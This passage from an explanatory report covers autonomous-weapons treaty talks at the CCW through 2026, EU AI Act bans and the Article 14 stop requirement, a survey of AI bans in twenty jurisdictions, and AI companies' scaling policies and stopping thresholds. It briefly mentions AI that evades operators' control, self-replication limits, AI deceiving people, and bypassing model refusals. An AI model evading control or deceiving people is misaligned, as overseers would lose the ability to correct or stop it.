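|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous, because a person chose the truck |
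| ICRC | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous if it can only follow that truck |
| China, 2018 | Not covered, because the crew can stop it | Not covered, because it does not learn | Not covered |
| CCW expert group, 2026 | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered, unless it can choose another target |

The last row reflects a definition agreed in September 2026 by a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chairman stated before the final text was adopted that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. The group had rejected definitions based on a weapon's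 purpose or primary function.

That choice avoids a weakness of the laser protocol, under which a government can defend a laser by pointing to its other purpose.

The chairman also explained that a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If they give it only a category, such as "tanks", and let it decide which ones to attack, the definition covers it. The drone that follows one truck is therefore outside the definition, but it would be covered if a software update let it pick a different truck after losing the first behind some trees.

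### Banning some and restricting the rest

A ban on everything the ICRC calls autonomous would outlaw the guns that protect ships from missiles, and few governments would accept that. Most supporters of a treaty instead favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others.

In May 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that kept learning after launch might fall under this prohibition, because it could come to behave differently from how it behaved when its makers tested it. The ICRC also proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people.

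A tank is almost always a military target and can be recognized by its shape. A person's legal status is harder to determine and can change within seconds. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is protected, and a civilian who picks up a rifle to fight may lose protection. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to machines deciding who dies. Its proposed ban on weapons that target people would be clearer than its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, because it needs no agreement on how much unpredictability is too much. However, it would not prevent a weapon aimed at trucks from killing their drivers.

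Armies could use the remaining autonomous weapons within limits:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as radars or warships.
- **Time, area and scale:** short enough and small enough for a person to judge the particular attack.
- **Situation:** for example, only where there are no civilians.
- **Supervision:** a person who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

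The last limit would give each weapon a termination condition that depends on a working radio link. An army facing heavy jamming would have to choose between obeying the limit and using the weapons that jamming makes most attractive.

In August 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric repeated the call for both prohibitions. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" (quoted in Kampmark, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*).

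Some states accept two tiers but don't want new bans. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Japan and several allies proposed draft articles whose first tier covered only weapons that nobody could already use lawfully, such as a weapon designed to attack civilians. This tier would restate existing law, whereas the ICRC's would prohibit weapons that some armies consider lawful and useful.

### The case against a ban

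Opponents of new rules point to existing law, which requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. In September 2026 Russia told a meeting of CCW members that this law applies fully to weapons with AI. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions and wanted each state to decide its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript.

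Treaty supporters reply that the existing rules assume that a person judges each attack. If a commander releases a munition to search 100 square kilometres for six hours, it is unclear what the commander has judged, because traffic, civilians and weather will change in that time. Austria added at the same meeting that without common rules each country would interpret the law for itself. A reckless launch can still be condemned afterwards under existing law, but that law sets no specific limit on how long or how wide a search may be.

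A second argument is that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine, which feels no fear or anger, could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. The United States made a related case in a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of such technology. Russia also claims that the technology has large advantages.

Whether the claim is right depends on where armies use the weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that a system recognises 99% of soldiers and mistakes 1% of civilians for soldiers. In a town with 100 soldiers and 10,000 civilians, it would select 99 soldiers and about 100 civilians. On a stretch of front with 100 soldiers and ten civilians, it would select 99 soldiers and, nine times out of ten, no civilians. This is why the ICRC wants limits on the situations in which a weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself. Human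 soldiers make mistakes too, so a fair test would compare them with the system in the same place. Much of the promised precision also comes from better steering, which an army can use while a person still picks the target.

The hardest argument to answer is that rivals will cheat. Unlike a banned mine, an autonomous drone may look exactly like a lawful, remotely controlled one, and an officer can load new software in minutes. A country that kept the ban could face an enemy whose drones keep working despite jamming.

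Supporters answer that laws of war have never depended on every country obeying them, and that the Mine Ban Treaty led its members to destroy millions of mines although Russia never joined. They also say that large powers could gain from a treaty. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because the number an attacker can launch no longer depends on the number of operators. Ten thousand remotely controlled drones need thousands of operators, while a small armed group might launch the same number of autonomous ones. This gives powerful states a good reason to want a ban on cheap weapons that hunt people, but less reason to renounce expensive ones that only they can build.

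### Twelve years of meetings

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then created a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW had produced the laser ban, and the main military powers were members. But it decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

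The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Progress was slow after that. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 10* (2022) describes how Russia insisted on ten days of meetings for 2023 while many others wanted twenty, and how delegates cut the conclusions of the group's 2022 report to a brief outline.

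Frustrated governments also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In December 2023 it voted by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the secretary-general for a report on governments' views. A year later it voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold two days of consultations in New York. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed a third resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for the first two resolutions but opposed the third. The resolutions were not binding, but the votes showed how few governments openly opposed working on the problem.

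In July 2023 Guterres asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. That November CCW members gave the expert group a new mandate to agree on the "elements of an instrument", but let it leave open what kind of instrument that would be (text in United Nations, 2025). It was the group's first three-year mandate, and members asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands' mission to the Conference on Disarmament.

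The group did not finish early. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from its draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the CCW's annual meeting that November skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes. According to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate from the draft by August 2026, and 130 had at some point supported a binding treaty.

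### The September 2026 expert meeting

The experts' last session opened on 31 August 2026 under their Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch. He reminded delegates that their task was to agree on elements of an instrument, "nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations 2026, transcript). They had been working from a draft report he circulated in July and received a revised one on 3 September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

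On Friday he read out his explanation of the definition. He then stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for staying formally within a deadline, and told delegates to return at 7.30 that evening. They adopted the report that night. It covers, in addition to the definition:

- the application of existing law;
- a requirement for "control and human judgment";
- measures to reduce risk, including a requirement that users be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances;
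- responsibility and accountability.

In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result". Austria welcomed the agreement but said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

The report did not address autonomous weapons that target people, the subject of one of the ICRC's two proposed prohibitions. Its requirement that users understand a weapon's effects comes close to the other, but it restricts how weapons are used rather than banning a class of them.

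Governments that accepted the report could still read it very differently. Before joining the consensus, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the report created no new legal obligations. Turkey took the word "must" in the text to refer only to duties a country already had. It added that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, and that nothing in it required anyone to share source code or training data. An outside inspector would have great difficulty checking what a weapon can do without at least some access to its software. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an October analysis on the blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

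The experts recommended that the CCW's next review conference endorse their elements and decide, again by consensus, how to continue. Austria wanted a mandate for a treaty and warned that more discussion would settle nothing. China wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Russia wanted the group to remain a place for discussion and said that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive.

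### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported that day that the United States and Russia looked set to resist a push for binding rules. Russia delayed the start with a dispute over observers' rights, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026).

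Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Jurist reported that by the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold publishes with Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. Delegates did the final drafting behind closed doors, so some of his account relies on what they said in the corridors. The table follows his order of events.

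| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
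| Saturday, about 2.00 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty had already given up the word "protocol" in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly then objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States also resisted, though less absolutely, and preferred voluntary norms. Løvold describes both countries chipping away at the text.

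Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" probably mattered more than changing the verb. The phrase described the two tiers, and without it the mandate no longer requires the instrument to forbid anything. The phrase is also mild by the CCW's standards, since the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a treaty. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the 2026 mandate refers only to an instrument.

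CCW members had also used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, when they told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). By 2026 they had made some progress, moving from possible measures to an instrument, but the members opposed to a treaty had still not agreed to one.

Under the new mandate, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding. A country that wants no treaty can resist strong wording in the draft and later refuse to make even weak wording binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that tired negotiators thought the deal was better than nothing. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the deal a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, attributed the delay to diplomats being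 "very slow", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Routes around the veto

The same day, campaigners at the Future of Life Institute published *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere". There are three main ways to do so.

The first is in the CCW itself. Under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of members agree, the UN secretary-general must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the required majority at 65 of the 128 members, and by August 66 had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. That is only one more than required, and some of the 66 may not want to override Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt any protocol "in the same manner as this Convention".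 States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so opponents could claim a veto there as well.

Supporters could instead ask the General Assembly to start negotiations. The Assembly did this for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Or one government could invite willing countries to a separate conference, as Canada did for landmines.

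Either of the last two routes could produce a stronger text, including a ban on targeting people, because the countries that object most could not block it, though they probably would not sign it. The Mine Ban Treaty had some effect despite similar refusals, because campaigners could find mines and embarrass the armies that laid them. It is much harder to know what to look for with autonomous weapons.

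### What armies are already using

In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected and killed a person by itself. Most reports since then have been similarly uncertain.

The clearest evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies jam radio signals heavily. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using drones that lock on to a target chosen by the operator and finish the attack on their own. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. Commanders will not give up that advantage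 easily, and a ban would not require them to under most definitions of an autonomous weapon, because a person still chose the target.

Some weapons appear to go further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published an analysis saying that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could search for and select targets by itself. That claim comes from Russia's opponent in the war. Stop Killer Robots wrote in August 2026 that autonomous weapons were reaching the battlefield in Ukraine, and in November ABC News cited activists who said that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely.

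Experts can learn what a captured drone is capable of by examining its computer, which suits the definition agreed in September 2026, but they usually cannot tell whether a person chose the target in a particular strike. A treaty that restricted how armies use autonomous weapons would therefore be harder to enforce than one that banned a capability.

Human involvement can also become too slight to matter. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target in Gaza that an AI system called Lavender had suggested. The Israeli army disputed the account and said that analysts checked targets independently. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions in the table, because a person approves the strike. If the report is accurate, however, many of the campaigners' objections would still apply to it.

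The line is eroding in small technical steps. A drone that holds its lock on one truck for the last 300 metres needs only a small change to find the truck again after losing it, and another small change to accept another truck nearby as its target. Each step makes military sense under jamming, and an army can take it with a software update. Unlike the diplomats who banned blinding lasers, the experts who meet in 2027 will be writing rules for weapons that soldiers at the front already use.

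## Prohibited uses of AI in law, 2021 to 2026

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. The EU can pass most laws by majority vote, unlike the weapons talks in Geneva, where a single government could block a treaty. Article 5 of the Act is the best-known list of banned AI practices in any statute, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover practices such as manipulating customers and scanning crowds for suspects, but not weapons.

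*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that legislators assessed these risks in advance instead of leaving others to assess each case afterwards. Article 5 is therefore a set of rules in Kaplow's sense, but nearly all of them contain conditions. The table summarises Article 5 as it stood in 2024.

| Banned practice | Condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if this distorts their decisions and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
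| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Only if this distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or character | Only if they suffer for it in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
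| Building facial recognition databases from online or CCTV images | Only if the collection is untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to deduce race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Allowed for three purposes, with approval |

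An authority may have to prove a lot to enforce the ban on manipulation. If a shopping app uses AI to pressure a customer into a loan, the authority must show that the technique was deceptive, that the customer would otherwise have decided differently, and that the harm was significant. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques that caused physical or psychological harm. By April 2023, the draft reproduced in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) also covered deception and any "significant harm", which made the ban broader and vaguer.

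The ban on collecting facial images is closer to a bright line, because nobody has to prove harm. But *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that applying Article 5 "requires a case-by-case assessment".

*Article 99* sets the maximum fine at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €700 million. The limit for the EU's own institutions is €1.5 million, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Each country decides how far its authorities may fine its own public bodies, so a police force that breaks the ban on live facial recognition might pay nothing.

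### Live facial recognition by police

A live facial recognition system compares everyone who passes a camera with a watch list and alerts officers within seconds if it finds a match. The EU's proposed ban on these systems originally included exceptions. The European Parliament removed them, but negotiators restored them in the final talks.

| Date | Text | Police use in public places |
|---|---|---|
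| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Allowed only to find victims, prevent attacks or imminent threats to life, or find suspects in 32 categories of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years |
| December 2022 | National governments' position | Wider exceptions, including threats to critical infrastructure and any other crime with a maximum sentence of at least five years |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | No exceptions, for police or anyone else |
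| 2024 | Final Act | Allowed only to find certain victims and missing people, prevent attacks or imminent threats to life, or find suspects in 16 kinds of crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The EU's data protection authorities had called for a general ban in June 2021. Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, after rejecting an attempt by the main centre-right group to restore some exceptions. National governments would not accept a complete ban, and in December 2023 Parliament's negotiators dropped the demand for one. They obtained tighter conditions than the Commission had proposed, however, and kept several bans that Parliament had added, including the one on collecting facial images.

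Governments argued that police should be allowed to use facial recognition when it might find an abducted child or a terrorist on the run. If a camera in a railway station could pick out one face in seconds, they reasoned, a ban could lead to a death. They also thought that a short watch list and a judge's approval would protect everyone else.

Opponents replied that the system has to scan everyone in the station to find one person. People may stay away from a demonstration if they expect the police to identify them there. Some systems have also made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces. Opponents also feared that once a city had installed the cameras, a later government could expand their use just by adding crimes to the list.

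The exceptions also make a breach harder to recognise. Under Parliament's version, a live system in a street would have been evidence of a breach, as a stockpiled mine is under the Ottawa Treaty. The final text makes the legality of the cameras depend on whom the police are looking for and who gave permission, so a passer-by cannot judge it just by seeing them.

The exceptions have a detailed procedure. A country must first pass a law allowing such use. The police must then assess the effect on people's rights, register the system and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data, so the procedure includes a shutdown condition and a body with the power to apply it. The police must also report each use to two regulators.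 These records would help an inspector find careless breaches but not secret use, which would leave no records.

The ban covers only live use. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute, but looser rules apply to searching recorded footage the next day. The ban also applies only to using the system, so companies may still sell it to the police.

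### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this exclusion also applies to the bans in Article 5. An intelligence agency could therefore run live facial recognition in a station where the police could not. National governments defended the exclusion by arguing that the EU's treaties leave national security to them. Because of the exclusion, the Act also places no limit on the autonomous weapons discussed in Geneva.

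The Act also does not cover research on a system before its release or personal, non-professional use. Developers who release their software free under an open-source licence are exempt from much of the Act but not from Article 5, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires foreign companies to comply if they sell in the EU. It covers only sales within the EU, so a European company can still sell a banned system elsewhere.

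Article 5 does not prohibit a model that could evade its operators' control or help someone make a biological weapon. Later proposals for international red lines address these dangers.

### The stop function in Article 14

The Act permits "high-risk" systems under certain conditions. These include systems that select job applicants, mark exams, help run power grids or form part of a medical device. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

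The system must also stop "in a safe state". Cutting the power is enough for a treadmill, but a surgical robot may first have to withdraw its instrument from the patient. Companies have some discretion, because they only have to provide the stop function "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 requires a company to make it possible to stop a system, but does not specify when anyone must stop it. A separate article requires an organisation to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that this use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Regulators have separate powers to order a company to withdraw a system. If a hospital's diagnostic system starts missing tumours, Article 14 ensures that a doctor can halt it, but a regulator would need other powers to make every hospital stop using it.

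The duty also depends on what a system is for. A general-purpose model that writes software by itself for days needs no stop button under Article 14 unless someone makes it part of a high-risk system.

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which delayed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed the article because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

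Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, though public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without a stop function. Machinery, which includes many robots, now falls under a separate law, and the Commission must add similar requirements to that law by August 2028. EDRi, a European digital rights group, criticised the delay in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for leaving people without important safeguards for longer.

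### Enforcement since February 2025

Two days after the bans took effect, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain each ban with examples but are not binding. The rules on fines applied only from 2 August 2025, so for six months companies had to obey the bans but no authority could fine them for violations.

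About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. It described responsibility for the bans as highly scattered, with several authorities in the same country overseeing different bans. The lack of cases may mean that companies had dropped the banned practices or had never offered them in Europe. It may also mean that violations went undetected, since an employee is unlikely to notice that software is inferring her mood from her voice.

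Hungary provided an early test in March 2025, when its parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, which soon included the Budapest Pride march. Civil rights groups argued that this would break Article 5, because attending a banned march is not one of the 16 kinds of crime. But the ban on live use would not apply if the police photographed the crowd and searched for matches a day later.

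The July 2026 amendments put the EU's AI Office in charge of most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects one of these systems breaks the law can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. It can inspect companies' premises and impose fines. Enforcement is therefore less scattered for the biggest companies, but national authorities still supervise police use of AI.

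### The bans added in 2026

The same amendments added two bans to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed either. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, national governments introduced them in March 2026 and Parliament added a similar ban to its own position. The previous winter, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had made sexualised images of large numbers of real women and some children.

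A company breaks the new bans if it sells a system intended to make such material. It also breaks them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. Users break them only if they make the material deliberately.

The ban clearly covers an app advertised for undressing people in photographs. For a general image generator, a regulator has to decide whether the filters were good enough, so the ban again depends on a standard rather than a bright line. Legislators accepted this because banning every system able to produce such images could have removed most image generators from the market. They stated that the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying capability.

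### Bans in twenty jurisdictions

Most bans in other jurisdictions also apply to uses of AI. In an August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues searched the official sources of nineteen countries and the EU and recorded every relevant provision adopted or published by 30 July 2026, including proposed laws and non-binding guidance. They included only provisions directed at general-purpose AI or its particular harms, such as deepfakes, and excluded defence and national security. They used an AI model to find and label many of the provisions, checked each one against the original text, and asked outside experts to review the findings for each jurisdiction.

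Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 concerned a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses were legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. The United Arab Emirates had ten of the 24 capability bans, most of them in documents without legal force.

No ban specified a level of ability that would trigger it. Only one concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned cyberattacks. On loss of control, Emirati ethics guidelines said AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, and an Australian state's framework called for kill switches and limits on self-replication.

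More than half of the 127 bans had no provision for detecting breaches. Most of the others relied on companies to monitor themselves or did not specify a monitor. By the study's percentages, only about eight bans assigned monitoring to someone other than the regulated party.

A paragraph in a voluntary guideline counts the same as a criminal offence in these totals, so they are a poor measure of how strict a country is. The researchers also chose the countries deliberately, so the sample may not be typical. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan accounted for more than half of the bans on uses, so the ratio partly reflects how those three write laws.

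### Why legislators find uses easier to ban

Legislators can often ban a use by extending an existing law. Schwab and colleagues found that bans were most common where the conduct was already illegal, because the law identified who had to comply and who would enforce it. For example, in September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority used existing privacy law to fine Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a database of faces from the internet. The ban on this practice in Article 5 of the EU AI Act took effect five months later.

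A use is also easier to describe than a capability. A judge can understand "inferring emotions in the workplace" without technical tests, whereas a ban on a capability needs a test and a failing score. Most of the evaluation rules in the study named a type of test without saying what result would be unacceptable.

A capability with a harmful use often has other uses that people want to keep. Face-matching software can search a crowd for a suspect, but it can also unlock a phone, so banning the software would affect phone owners too. A ban on one use affects fewer people, so it creates fewer opponents.

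The researchers also suggest that the countries in the study regulate the people and companies they can reach because none of these countries has a leading AI developer. This can only be part of the explanation, because a country can bar a foreign company from selling a dangerous model there, and the EU already imposes duties on foreign developers.

The drawback of banning uses is that authorities can usually enforce a ban only after someone has broken it. The 2026 ban on sexual images partly avoids this problem, because an inspector can try to produce such images before the product goes on sale, and the result is easy to recognise. It is much harder to judge whether a model's answers would really help someone build a weapon.

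## AI companies' own stopping points, 2023 to 2026

Few legislators have banned dangerous AI capabilities, so most existing limits on them are in documents that AI companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, six months after an open letter asked every laboratory to pause training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy relied on what Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, the company had to have matching safeguards in place or pause until it did.

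People can agree on an if-then commitment without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. An engineer who thinks it will be twenty years before a model can help build a biological weapon can accept the same rule as a colleague who expects it next spring, because the rule requires little until a model gets close to that capability.

### The first policy

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models in 2023 needed only ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone carry out a catastrophic attack would need ASL-3, which included filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

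The company had to identify a dangerous model before it finished training it. It promised to run tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly missed triggering the warning would be tested again after a fourfold increase, when it would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute (6 ÷ 4) to become dangerous.

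In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one field to provide the sixfold margin. It said its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. The second version of the policy, published that month, extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the tests specified in advance. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

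Anthropic's staff ran the tests, its executives decided whether a model had reached a threshold, and only Anthropic could impose the pause. The policy also allowed exceptions, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

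### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The original signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

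More AI companies have signed this promise to stop than any other, but each company chose its own thresholds, and the text provided for no inspector or penalty. The signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. A year after the deadline, Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none.

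Governments have since turned part of the promise into law. California, New York and the EU now require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but California's law lets each developer define its own thresholds.

### Where other companies say they would stop

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could add to existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI may not release it without sufficient safeguards. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified sufficient safeguards.

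Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels". The first version, in May 2024, mentioned pausing development if safeguards were not ready. The September 2025 version relies mainly on approvals. A model that reaches a critical level can be released only after a company body accepts a written case that the risk is manageable.

| Framework | Stopping point | What happens if rivals are less careful |
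|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause if a model reaches the next level before the safeguards are ready | Can loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt development at "Critical"; no release at "High" without safeguards | May adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No release at a critical level without an approved safety case | Adoption of its safeguards may depend on what others do |
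| Meta, February 2025 | Stop development at "critical" and withhold release at "high" if it cannot reduce the risk | Counts only harm that its model would "uniquely" enable |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay only in two competitive situations | Generally has no duty to delay |

OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it relax a requirement if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it must keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Meta's threshold depends on whether its model uniquely enables a harm, so the model may not reach the threshold if a rival has already released one that gives the same dangerous help.

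Most of the thresholds use phrases such as "significantly help" or "severe harm", which two honest testers could apply differently. A few use numbers. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. An outsider could partly check this from release dates, but only after months of very rapid progress. xAI's August 2025 framework set a target for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. This is easy to measure, but it tests whether the model refuses, not what it could do if someone bypassed its refusals.

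### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, contains no such commitment. Anthropic also dropped its own promise to meet RAND's Security Level 4, a standard intended to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model, and now recommends it for the whole industry.

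Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It replaced its earlier pledge with a public list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept two situations in which the company would delay development and release. Both concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

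- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- **Every close competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

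Anthropic has neither duty if even one careless rival is close behind, because it is then not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. A model that can help make biological weapons but cannot greatly speed up AI research also creates no duty to delay.

The second situation resembles Schelling's account of poison gas, in which each army held back because it expected the other to do the same. Soldiers could tell when the other side used gas, but one AI company can rarely see how well another guards its models. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often not have enough information to know whether either situation applied.

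### Anthropic's reasons and the replies
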